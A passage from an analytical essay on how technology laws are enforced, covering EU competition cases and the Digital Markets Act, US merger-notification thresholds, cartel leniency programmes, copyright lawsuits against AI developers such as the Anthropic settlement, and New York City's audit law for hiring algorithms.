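The Commission had to define the markets, show that Google dominated them, explain how each restriction could harm competition and answer Google's justifications. The courts then had to decide how much proof the law requires. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission need not always work out what would have happened without the conduct, or show that the conduct could exclude rivals as efficient as Google. Those rulings should make later cases easier.

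### Duties listed in advance

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) tries to shorten such cases by removing most of this argument. The Commission designates certain large technology companies as "gatekeepers", and the law lists what they must and must not do. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper by showing that the company broke one of these rules, without proving that competition suffered.

One of these duties came directly from an older case. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission opened a case in 2010 over Google's favouring of its own services in search results and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017. The DMA then banned the practice for gatekeepers. The Act also works like the announced focus group in Lando and Shavell's tax example, because the chosen firms know that the regulator is watching them and cannot easily leave the group.

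The Commission imposed the first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Both came about a year after the investigations opened, according to the law firm Steptoe. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers outside the Play Store. That investigation took about 28 months, compared with 39 months between the formal opening of the Android case and the fine.

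Proving a breach of a listed duty can still take a lot of work. According to PPC Land, the search decision runs to 153 pages and identifies nine Google services, including a solitaire game, that ranked above comparable rivals. The DMA also does not speed up the courts. If Google appealed and the courts took as long as they did in the Android case, the final judgment would come in 2034.

The companies changed some of their conduct much sooner. In June 2025 Apple revised its European App Store terms to let developers point users to outside offers, though it charges fees on the resulting sales. Meta, which the Commission had fined for making users either pay or accept personalised advertising, committed in December 2025 to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising. Google had proposed changes before its fine, and the Commission called the proposed changes to search "substantial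 progress towards compliance", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

The threat of further penalties probably matters more to these companies than the first fine. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and can then charge up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. At an annual turnover of $400 billion, roughly that of Google's parent Alphabet, the maximum charge is about $55 million a day, which would exceed Google's fine of about $1.02 billion in 19 days.

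### The mergers nobody reviews

Long cases are a particular problem for mergers, because authorities struggle to separate companies that have already combined. When the El Paso Natural Gas Company bought its only potential rival in one market, the American government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires firms to notify the government of large mergers and wait, usually 30 days, before completing them.

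Smaller deals are exempt from notification, so the authorities may never hear of a small merger that harms competition, even though it is as illegal as a large one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) links this size threshold to the agencies' limited resources. The economist Thomas Wollmann instead points to debates in Congress, where legislators argued that only very large mergers could do enough harm to deserve scrutiny.

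In February 2001 Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. Because the change affected which deals firms had to report but not which were legal, it came close to an experiment in lowering the chance of detection. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used it to study how firms respond. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that firms still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors (firms with the same industry code) with other mergers. If the economy had caused a change in merger activity, it should have affected all these groups similarly.

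The yearly averages below come from Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation*". They leave out 2001, the year of the change.

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly exempt deals** | | |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| **Deals still subject to notification** | | |
| Mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
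| Notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 286 | 250 |

The authorities investigated about 7.5% of deals in the newly exempt size range before the change and about 0.8% afterwards. For larger deals, the share stayed close to 19%. The figure of 12 investigations is an estimate, because Wollmann had data from only one of the two federal agencies and doubled its count.

Mergers became less common in both groups after 2000, but mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals relative to the others. Wollmann estimated that the change led to 324 more mergers between competitors each year. At the average revenue of the companies bought, that is about $50 billion of output over ten years. The result barely changed when he left out deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison for small ones, or the software industry, which had many of the exempt mergers.

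Before 2001 the authorities blocked an average of only 13 mergers of any size each year. The prospect of review had therefore probably deterred many more mergers than the authorities blocked, even though they investigated fewer than one in ten of the smaller deals.

### Whether the missing reviews did harm

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the threshold changed merger activity but argued that the effects on competition remained unclear. Industry codes are much broader than the markets in which firms compete. In 52 of 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, the relevant code covered at least 100 times the apparent market. Many of the "competitors" in Wollmann's data may therefore not have competed with each other. Firms may also have merged more because merging had become cheaper, or because they no longer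 feared that the authorities would wrongly block a harmless deal. Wollmann wrote that his findings did not show which threshold was best, since exemptions also save money and free staff for other cases.

*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) later tested for harm directly by comparing mergers just below and just above the notification threshold. It covered only purchases of publicly traded companies, whose prices the parties cannot easily adjust to avoid notification. The combined firms spent less on research and obtained fewer patents after unreported mergers than after reported ones. Competitors' share prices also rose more when an unreported merger was announced, which fits weaker competition better than greater efficiency.

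Wollmann, in *How to Get Away with Merger*, studied American dialysis clinics, whose patients need treatment several times a week and so choose among those nearby. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017. Firms had to report roughly half of these deals, and the rest were exempt. The authorities required the buyer to give up clinics in almost 90% of cases where a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated. They almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%. Wollmann estimated that reviewing every deal would have brought $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million, not counting what firms would have spent on notifications.

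Hospital mergers are a counterexample. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, examined 558 of them from 2009 to 2016 and found that prices rose by about 5% on average, with no evidence of larger increases after unreported mergers. They suggest that insurers may have told the authorities about worrying deals whether or not the hospitals had to report them. Insurers negotiate with hospitals, so they have the knowledge and motive to complain, which dialysis patients usually lack. Among reported mergers, prices rose more after those the authorities had investigated in depth and then allowed, so a lack of information was not the authorities' only problem.

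Firms also seem to hide exempt deals. Wollmann's first study had to leave out the 60% of mergers with unpublished prices. His *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that after 2001 deals with undisclosed prices became almost 50% more common relative to the rest, and that among these deals, mergers between competitors also increased. Competition lawyers had been warning clients that a public announcement could attract the authorities' attention.

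### Rewarding the first cartel member to confess

Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, are even harder to find than small mergers. Many authorities therefore run leniency programmes. The first member to confess and fully cooperate escapes punishment, and its evidence helps to convict the others. The US Department of Justice has offered a generous version since August 1993.

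Suppose two firms can each earn another €10 million from their cartel, a convicted firm pays a €50 million fine, and the authority has a 5% chance of finding the cartel on its own. Without leniency, a firm that stays silent has an expected fine of only €2.5 million, so neither firm has a reason to confess. With leniency, the first firm to confess pays nothing, and a firm that stays silent while its partner confesses pays the full €50 million. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each pays €25 million on average. A firm therefore does better to confess if it thinks its partner is more than 23% likely to do so.

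Inspectors still matter because each firm's suspicion that the other will confess depends partly on the risk of discovery. If the authority had a 15% chance of finding the cartel unaided, a firm that saw a 9% chance that the other would confess would have enough reason to confess first. An authority that spends all its staff time processing confessions could therefore weaken the threat that leads firms to confess.

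The evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. More convictions could mean that an authority is finding more cartels or that firms are forming more. The economist Nathan Miller addressed this problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) by modeling how cartels form and collapse. If leniency works, discoveries should first jump, as existing cartels break up, and later fall below their old level, as fewer new ones form. Miller tested the model on every American cartel indictment over 20 years, and the results were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

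This evidence is indirect and comes from one country with no comparison group, so other changes in enforcement could explain part of the pattern. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the EU's 1996 programme found no evidence that the programme made collusion harder, although his data ended soon after an important revision in 2002.

Firms may also learn to exploit leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that companies that collude on several products may form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable ones, which they can confess to so that convictions in the more valuable products are less likely. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices charged by those that remained.

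Leniency depends on at least two parties knowing about the violation and distrusting each other. An AI developer that skips a safety test on its own has no partner who might confess first, so a duty to report its own incidents does not put the same pressure on it. But its employees may know about the skipped test, and they could create similar pressure if the law protected or rewarded them for reporting it.

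### Competition cases about AI

Large AI developers have often tied themselves to cloud companies through investments and supply contracts instead of mergers, and authorities have struggled to fit these partnerships into merger law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in March 2025 that it could not review the deal as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It had dropped its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic in 2024, partly because Anthropic's British turnover was too small. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on both partnerships and on Google's with Anthropic. The report warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for rivals to get computing power, but the commission did not challenge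 any of them.

The European Commission has concentrated on companies that control how AI products reach users. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta's terms for WhatsApp, which kept rival AI chatbots off a service that businesses use to reach customers. That month it also began investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI-generated answers. Both are traditional competition cases, so they could take years.

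The DMA offers a quicker procedure in which the Commission tells a gatekeeper exactly how to carry out a duty. The procedure does not allow fines (European Commission, 2026), but it removes the excuse that the duty was unclear. On 27 January 2026 the Commission began two such proceedings against Google, one on giving rival AI services access to Android features and the other on sharing search data. In April it proposed that Google share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival search engines on fair terms (European Commission, *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data*, 2026). By July it had issued decisions in both proceedings.

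Google and Meta were natural choices because they control services that AI developers need, they are already legally designated as gatekeepers, and the Commission has investigated both for years, so a new case takes less work to start. But the Commission treated Google's newer products more cautiously than its older ones. When it fined Google over search in July, it said it would keep discussing how the decision applied to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Axios.

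Small AI developers are more likely to benefit from these cases than to face one, since the DMA's duties and the ban on abusing a dominant position do not apply to them. They are more likely to encounter competition law when a larger company buys them. In the United States, the merger notification threshold was $101 million in 2022, but Wollmann notes that it could be as high as $404 million for a company whose main assets are patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property that does not appear on its balance sheet. Many AI startups fit this description, so a large developer could buy a promising rival for several hundred million dollars without having to notify the authorities.

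## Copyright: enforcement by those who can afford to sue

Copyright owners such as publishers can sue an AI company directly for infringement, without waiting for the European Commission or any other authority. No agency inspects AI developers for copyright violations, so the chance of a penalty depends on whether an owner finds out, decides to sue and can afford to.

Copyright owners choose whom to sue for their own benefit. Suppose a publisher has a 40% chance of winning $50 million from a developer, and the suit costs $5 million. If the developer can pay in full, the publisher gains an average of $15 million by suing. If the developer has only $2 million, the publisher loses an average of $4.2 million, even though the violation is the same.

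A suit is more attractive to a copyright owner when good evidence raises the chance of winning, or when the developer might agree to a licence and pay every year. Suing a famous developer also brings publicity, which may lead other developers to negotiate. An owner may sue even a poor startup to stop it from competing.

### Infringement that owners leave alone

Copyright owners ignore a great deal of infringement. *Tolerated Use*, by the law professor Tim Wu (2008), defines "tolerated uses" as those that technically infringe a copyright but that the owner accepts. His example in a Slate article, also called *Tolerated Use*, is Harry Potter fan sites. In 2001 lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to the teenagers who ran them. The studio later left most of the sites alone, but still acted against erotic sites and large ones that sold unauthorised merchandise.

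Legislators often dealt with earlier waves of mass infringement through compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work for a set fee. Wu thought a different system was emerging, in which a use goes ahead unless the owner objects. He proposed that owners publish a "no action policy" on uses they will not sue over, much as a regulator publishes its enforcement priorities.

The blog opendotdotdot quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asking Wu, "Why should we tolerate tolerated use?" Lessig wanted the law to permit most noncommercial uses outright. His objection matters most to people who invest in what they make, because a copyright owner can stop tolerating a use once it becomes profitable.

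### The lawsuits against file sharers

In June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced that it would sue individuals who shared music on peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files from one another's computers. It filed its first 261 suits that September. By the time it ended the campaign in December 2008, it had sued about 35,000 people.

The RIAA's lawsuits against file sharers came close to the rare and severe punishment that is optimal in Becker's model. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars, but Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who refused, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The RIAA's investigators looked for people who offered many files. They could see an internet address but not the person behind it, so they could not choose defendants by wealth. One of the first people sued was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother paid $2,000.

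Most file sharers faced a tiny expected penalty. If 20 million Americans shared files during those five years and defendants paid $4,000 on average, the expected penalty was $7 per file sharer, less than the price of an album.

File sharers reacted to the RIAA's threat to sue before it had sued any of them, as websites reacted to the GDPR in its first week. In the week ending 6 July 2003, visitors to the Morpheus network fell 15% from the week before, to 231,000, and visitors to iMesh fell 16%, according to Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat*. The Independence Day holiday that week may explain part of the drop.

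Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, followed file sharers for longer, recording the activity of 2,056 users of Kazaa, then a leading network, in 2003 and 2004 without contacting them. They drew the users from the 6,000 most active and balanced the sample by musical genre. Users at first shared fewer files in response to the legal threats, and heavy and light sharers reacted differently. But a wide selection of music remained available. If 10,000 people offer a song and 9,000 of them stop, 1,000 copies are still available.

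The study had no comparison group, because the threats were public and aimed at everyone. It also tracked heavy users, who had the most reason to worry. The RIAA's investigators looked for people offering files, so a user could stop offering them and keep downloading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that record companies might do better to try new business strategies than to sue potential customers.

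Bachmann (2007) wrote in *Lesson Spurned?* that the RIAA mainly wanted to educate the public and deter the mass of users, and noted that the few existing studies suggested most downloaders had little sense of doing wrong. Kazaa's owners agreed in 2006 to pay the record companies more than $100 million, but users had already moved to other networks, and by most counts file sharing was more common when the campaign ended than when it began. The RIAA then asked internet providers to warn customers who shared music. Cheap legal streaming later gave listeners an alternative.

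### The Anthropic settlement

In 2024, a group of authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The case depended on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, based partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. But he found that Anthropic had infringed their rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

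Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The company pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers only past conduct and does not release Anthropic from claims about what Claude writes. It is also not a fee for training, which Alsup had already ruled lawful.

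Statutory damages made the sum possible. Under American copyright law, the owner of a registered work can claim these damages without proving a loss. They are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. Owners generally have to register a work before the infringement to qualify, which is one reason the settlement covers far fewer books than the library held.

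| Amount per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|
| $750 (normal minimum) | $0.36 billion |
| About $3,100 (settlement, before lawyers' fees) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (normal maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.3 billion |

If Anthropic expected a jury to award either the statutory minimum or the maximum for wilful infringement, a 1.6% chance of the maximum would have made the expected award equal to the settlement. The company could afford to pay the settlement, as it announced that same September that it had raised $13 billion.

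Few authors could have brought such a case alone, because a trial costs far more than $3,000. The authors could sue because American law allows a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Lawyers take the financial risk in return for a share of the proceeds, here more than $101 million.

Where the law sets no such amounts, owners ask for much less. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun is suing the AI search company Perplexity for about £83 for each of 119,467 articles, or £9.9 million, plus lost advertising revenue, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). If those articles were registered in the United States and a court counted each one separately, the normal statutory minimum would be about $90 million.

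The settlement gives rich developers a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 and pirating it risks $3,000, a 0.7% chance of having to pay is enough to deter a company that can pay in full. A startup that needed 50,000 books would save $1 million by pirating them. If it had only $2 million to lose, the chance of having to pay would need to be above 50% to deter it.

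### Who gets sued

The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 56 American copyright suits against AI companies by October 2025 (*Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI*, 2025) and 128 by 19 July 2026 (*Latest US Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies*, 2026). Owners filed eight more in November 2026 (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026). The settlement probably encouraged some of these suits, and several repeat the claim about pirated books that had succeeded against Anthropic. But AI products multiplied in the same period, so the settlement may not be the main cause of the increase.

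The table lists the best-known defendants and the developers that copyright owners have mostly left alone. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run.

| Group | Sued | Left alone, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Large American companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia, xAI | Amazon, until at least October 2025 |
| Smaller commercial developers | Ross Intelligence, Perplexity, Cohere, Midjourney, Runway, Suno, Udio | Most startups |
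| Chinese developers | MiniMax | DeepSeek and Moonshot, in American courts |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Meta, Stability AI, Nvidia | Mistral, in the news publishers' suits that Press Gazette listed to May 2026 |
| Universities | No well-known suit over AI training | Nearly all |

Copyright owners now sue almost every large American AI company. In March 2026 the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books, which had opted out of the Anthropic settlement, sued eight companies at once, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Owners have also begun to sue executives. In May, Elsevier and other publishers sued both Meta and Mark Zuckerberg personally, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026).

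Small developers are mostly sued when they compete with a copyright owner. Thomson Reuters sued the startup Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its legal database, Westlaw, to build a rival search tool. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the case, years before a court ruled on fair use in the case. In July 2026 Sony Music filed a second suit against the music generator Udio over 30,117 recordings, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026). At the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement, that would come to about $4.5 billion, far more than a startup could pay. Sony may want a licensing deal instead, since its rivals Universal and Warner settled with Udio in late 2025 and agreed to license their music to it.

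Copyright owners are also more likely to sue when they can see the evidence. The July issue of that monthly summary, whose publisher represents copyright owners, describes a suit by Evox Productions, which photographs cars. Evox found more than 100,000 links to its pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of images for training AI, and sued four companies, including Stability AI, which Evox says funded the list. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, is not a defendant. Evox could count its pictures because the list was public, so developers have a reason to keep their training data secret.

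MiniMax, a Chinese company, was vulnerable to a lawsuit for a similar reason. Anyone can see that its video generator, Hailuo AI, can produce near-perfect likenesses of famous film characters. A California court found the claims of Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. plausible, according to a news report quoted on the blog kipcurrierethics (2026), so the case can proceed. A copyright owner who suspects that a Chinese language model was trained on its books has less evidence to show a court, and would struggle to collect an American judgment in China.

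Universities have less money than large developers, and courts treat research more favorably than commercial use. American state universities are also largely immune from copyright damages. Academic publishers still sued officials of Georgia State University in 2008 over digital course readings and fought the case for 12 years.

Meta can pay damages for how it trained its open-weight Llama models, but it cannot recall the copies that other firms have downloaded. Those firms benefit from the same training, and copyright owners rarely have a reason to look for them.

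### A rule for everyone or a price for the rich

If suits against a few rich companies settle what the law requires, small developers can learn the rules without being sued. Some rulings have had influence well beyond the defendants. In July 2026 the High Court of Delhi, ruling provisionally for OpenAI against the news agency ANI, cited the American decisions in the Anthropic and Meta cases. A week later a Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno, finding that Suno's model contained copies of protected songs and that American fair use would not excuse copying songs from online streams to train it.

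But developers still have few rulings to learn from, and settlements set no precedent. Owners had brought 107 suits by mid-February 2026, but courts worldwide had made only seven decisions on AI training, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). The Copyright Alliance's *Mid-Year Review* (2025) called the Anthropic and Meta rulings conflicting at times and predicted that they would have little effect on other cases.

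The first American appeals ruling on the subject came in the case against Ross, which had shut down more than five years earlier. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong to let Thomson Reuters claim copyright in its headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

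In the case with the most at stake, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, is still considering whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. OpenAI says its models learn from the works rather than reproducing them, while publishers say that unlicensed copying creates products that compete with theirs.

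Large developers are paying for licences. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year, and agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years. News Corp has since signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. CNN sued Perplexity after the two failed to agree on a licence, and said, "There is no free option." A copyright owner can also sue one developer and license its work to another, as the New York Times did with OpenAI and Amazon.

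Licensing money goes mainly to copyright owners who could afford a long lawsuit. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. A small publisher may therefore get neither a licence deal nor a realistic chance to sue. At OpenAI's reported rates, licences from ten publishers would cost a developer at least $10 million a year, which most startups could not pay. But smaller firms can afford some deals. The French developer Mistral has a licence from the news agency Agence France-Presse, and the startup ProRata has agreements with more than 500 publications.

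These payments could also help change the law. In its brief in the OpenAI case, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a market for training licences now exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Market harm counts against fair use, so each licence a rich company buys would strengthen the argument that every developer needs one. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases rejected this argument, and the Meta judge called it circular, because an owner could claim to lose a fee from any use it had not licensed.

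If Stein accepts the argument and higher courts agree, small developers will need licences too. Owners would still have little reason to sue most of them, so many would probably go on training without paying. American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and many courts start the count only when the owner discovers the infringement. A startup could therefore face a claim over an old model once it is rich enough to be worth suing.

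## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Rejected job applicants usually cannot tell whether software ranked their applications. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to make this visible. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and researchers and auditors have measured compliance with it for longer than with any other AI-specific rule.

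### What employers must do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, classify or rank job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if:

- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year;
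- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website;
- the employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor calculates the rate at which people of each sex and race advance, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) advance, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

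Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. The law places no duties on the company that made the tool, so if 200 employers use the same product, the city has to check 200 firms instead of one.

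The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe between about $182,000 and $547,000. If an audit cost $50,000, a 27% chance of paying the lower sum or a 9% chance of paying the higher one would make the audit worthwhile. The fines are therefore large enough to deter many employers if the city imposes them.

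The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. It asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type. But applicants are unlikely to know either if the employer sent no notice, and even a lawful notice need not name the tool.

### Few audits, and no way to count violations

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it gives little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not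 see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Wright and colleagues give seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The table compares each with the text of the law.

| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
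| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It paid for an audit and chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

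The third reason is probably common. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of the employer's own staff.

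The law would cover an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and gives interviews and experience 30% each. It would not cover an employer that uses the same software but weights all three equally, though an applicant would see no difference between them. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say they are not covered if they make sure human managers play the predominant role.

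In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit published by employers, software vendors and auditors that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the law may not cover much of that software. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to check later whether they had complied.

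The published results look good, perhaps because employers withhold bad ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below that level, and several had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, though this may have been because it stopped using the tool.

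Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result because a rejected applicant or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, could use it as evidence. Suppose publishing a low ratio adds a 5% chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit. With the $50,000 audit, compliance would then cost an expected $550,000, slightly more than the maximum fines for a year of daily violations. The employer would save money by breaking the city's law even if it were certain to be caught.

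Favorable published results can also mislead. After accounting for applicants whose race or sex was unknown, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule. The city's example leaves out 250 such applicants. If all of them were Black and 80 advanced, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.76.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

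The department had received very few complaints. In 2024 a spokesperson said there had been none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The Comptroller's auditors found one possible reason when they called 311, the city's information and complaint line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

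The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. If the department recognised only one violation in 17, and only a quarter of telephone complaints reached it, a phone complaint had about a 1.5% chance of leading it to a real violation. The figure is rough, because the 17 were only potential violations and investigating a complaint is different from reading a published audit.

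How the department chose those 32 companies may matter more than how well it reviewed them. It took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had published nothing was not on the lists, so it faced less scrutiny than one that had tried to comply and made a mistake.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources were the reason it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to:

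- make its instructions for complaints clearer and track each complaint from start to finish;
- train staff across its divisions;
- check whether employers renew their audits every year;
- consult the technology office;
- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

The city agency that enforces the law declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These steps were the most likely to show whether violations are widespread, so the agency's lack of evidence is a poor guide to how many employers comply.

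Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows such investigations. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If the Comptroller is right, the department relied on complaints partly by choice, not only because its staff was small.

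### A stronger department with other priorities

The department became more active in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools as a precaution.

Most of the department's new work concerns other matters, such as pricing and subscriptions. In October it proposed that companies disclose when they use automated customer service and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned rules on hidden fees, funeral prices and horse-drawn cabs, but none on hiring tools. In New York City's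 *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

The department does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026. It may still be investigating, and Levine has said that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But a larger staff will find few violations if it still begins its investigations with complaints and published audits.

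### How violations stay hidden

If an employer relies entirely on a hiring tool's score and ignores the law, its applicants receive no notice, so they have no reason to complain. Its website shows no audit, but neither does the website of a company that uses no such tool. If the department asks, the employer can say that its managers' judgment counts for more than the score. To disprove this, the department would need internal records or interviews with the people who made the decisions.

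The vague scope, the hidden facts that decide who is covered and the dependence on complaints reinforce one another. Proactive inspections would end the dependence on complaints, but the department would still have to argue with each employer about how much weight the employer gave a score. A computer can't detect an unlawful hiring decision the way it can detect a cookie banner with no reject button. Rules whose breach is visible avoid much of this problem.

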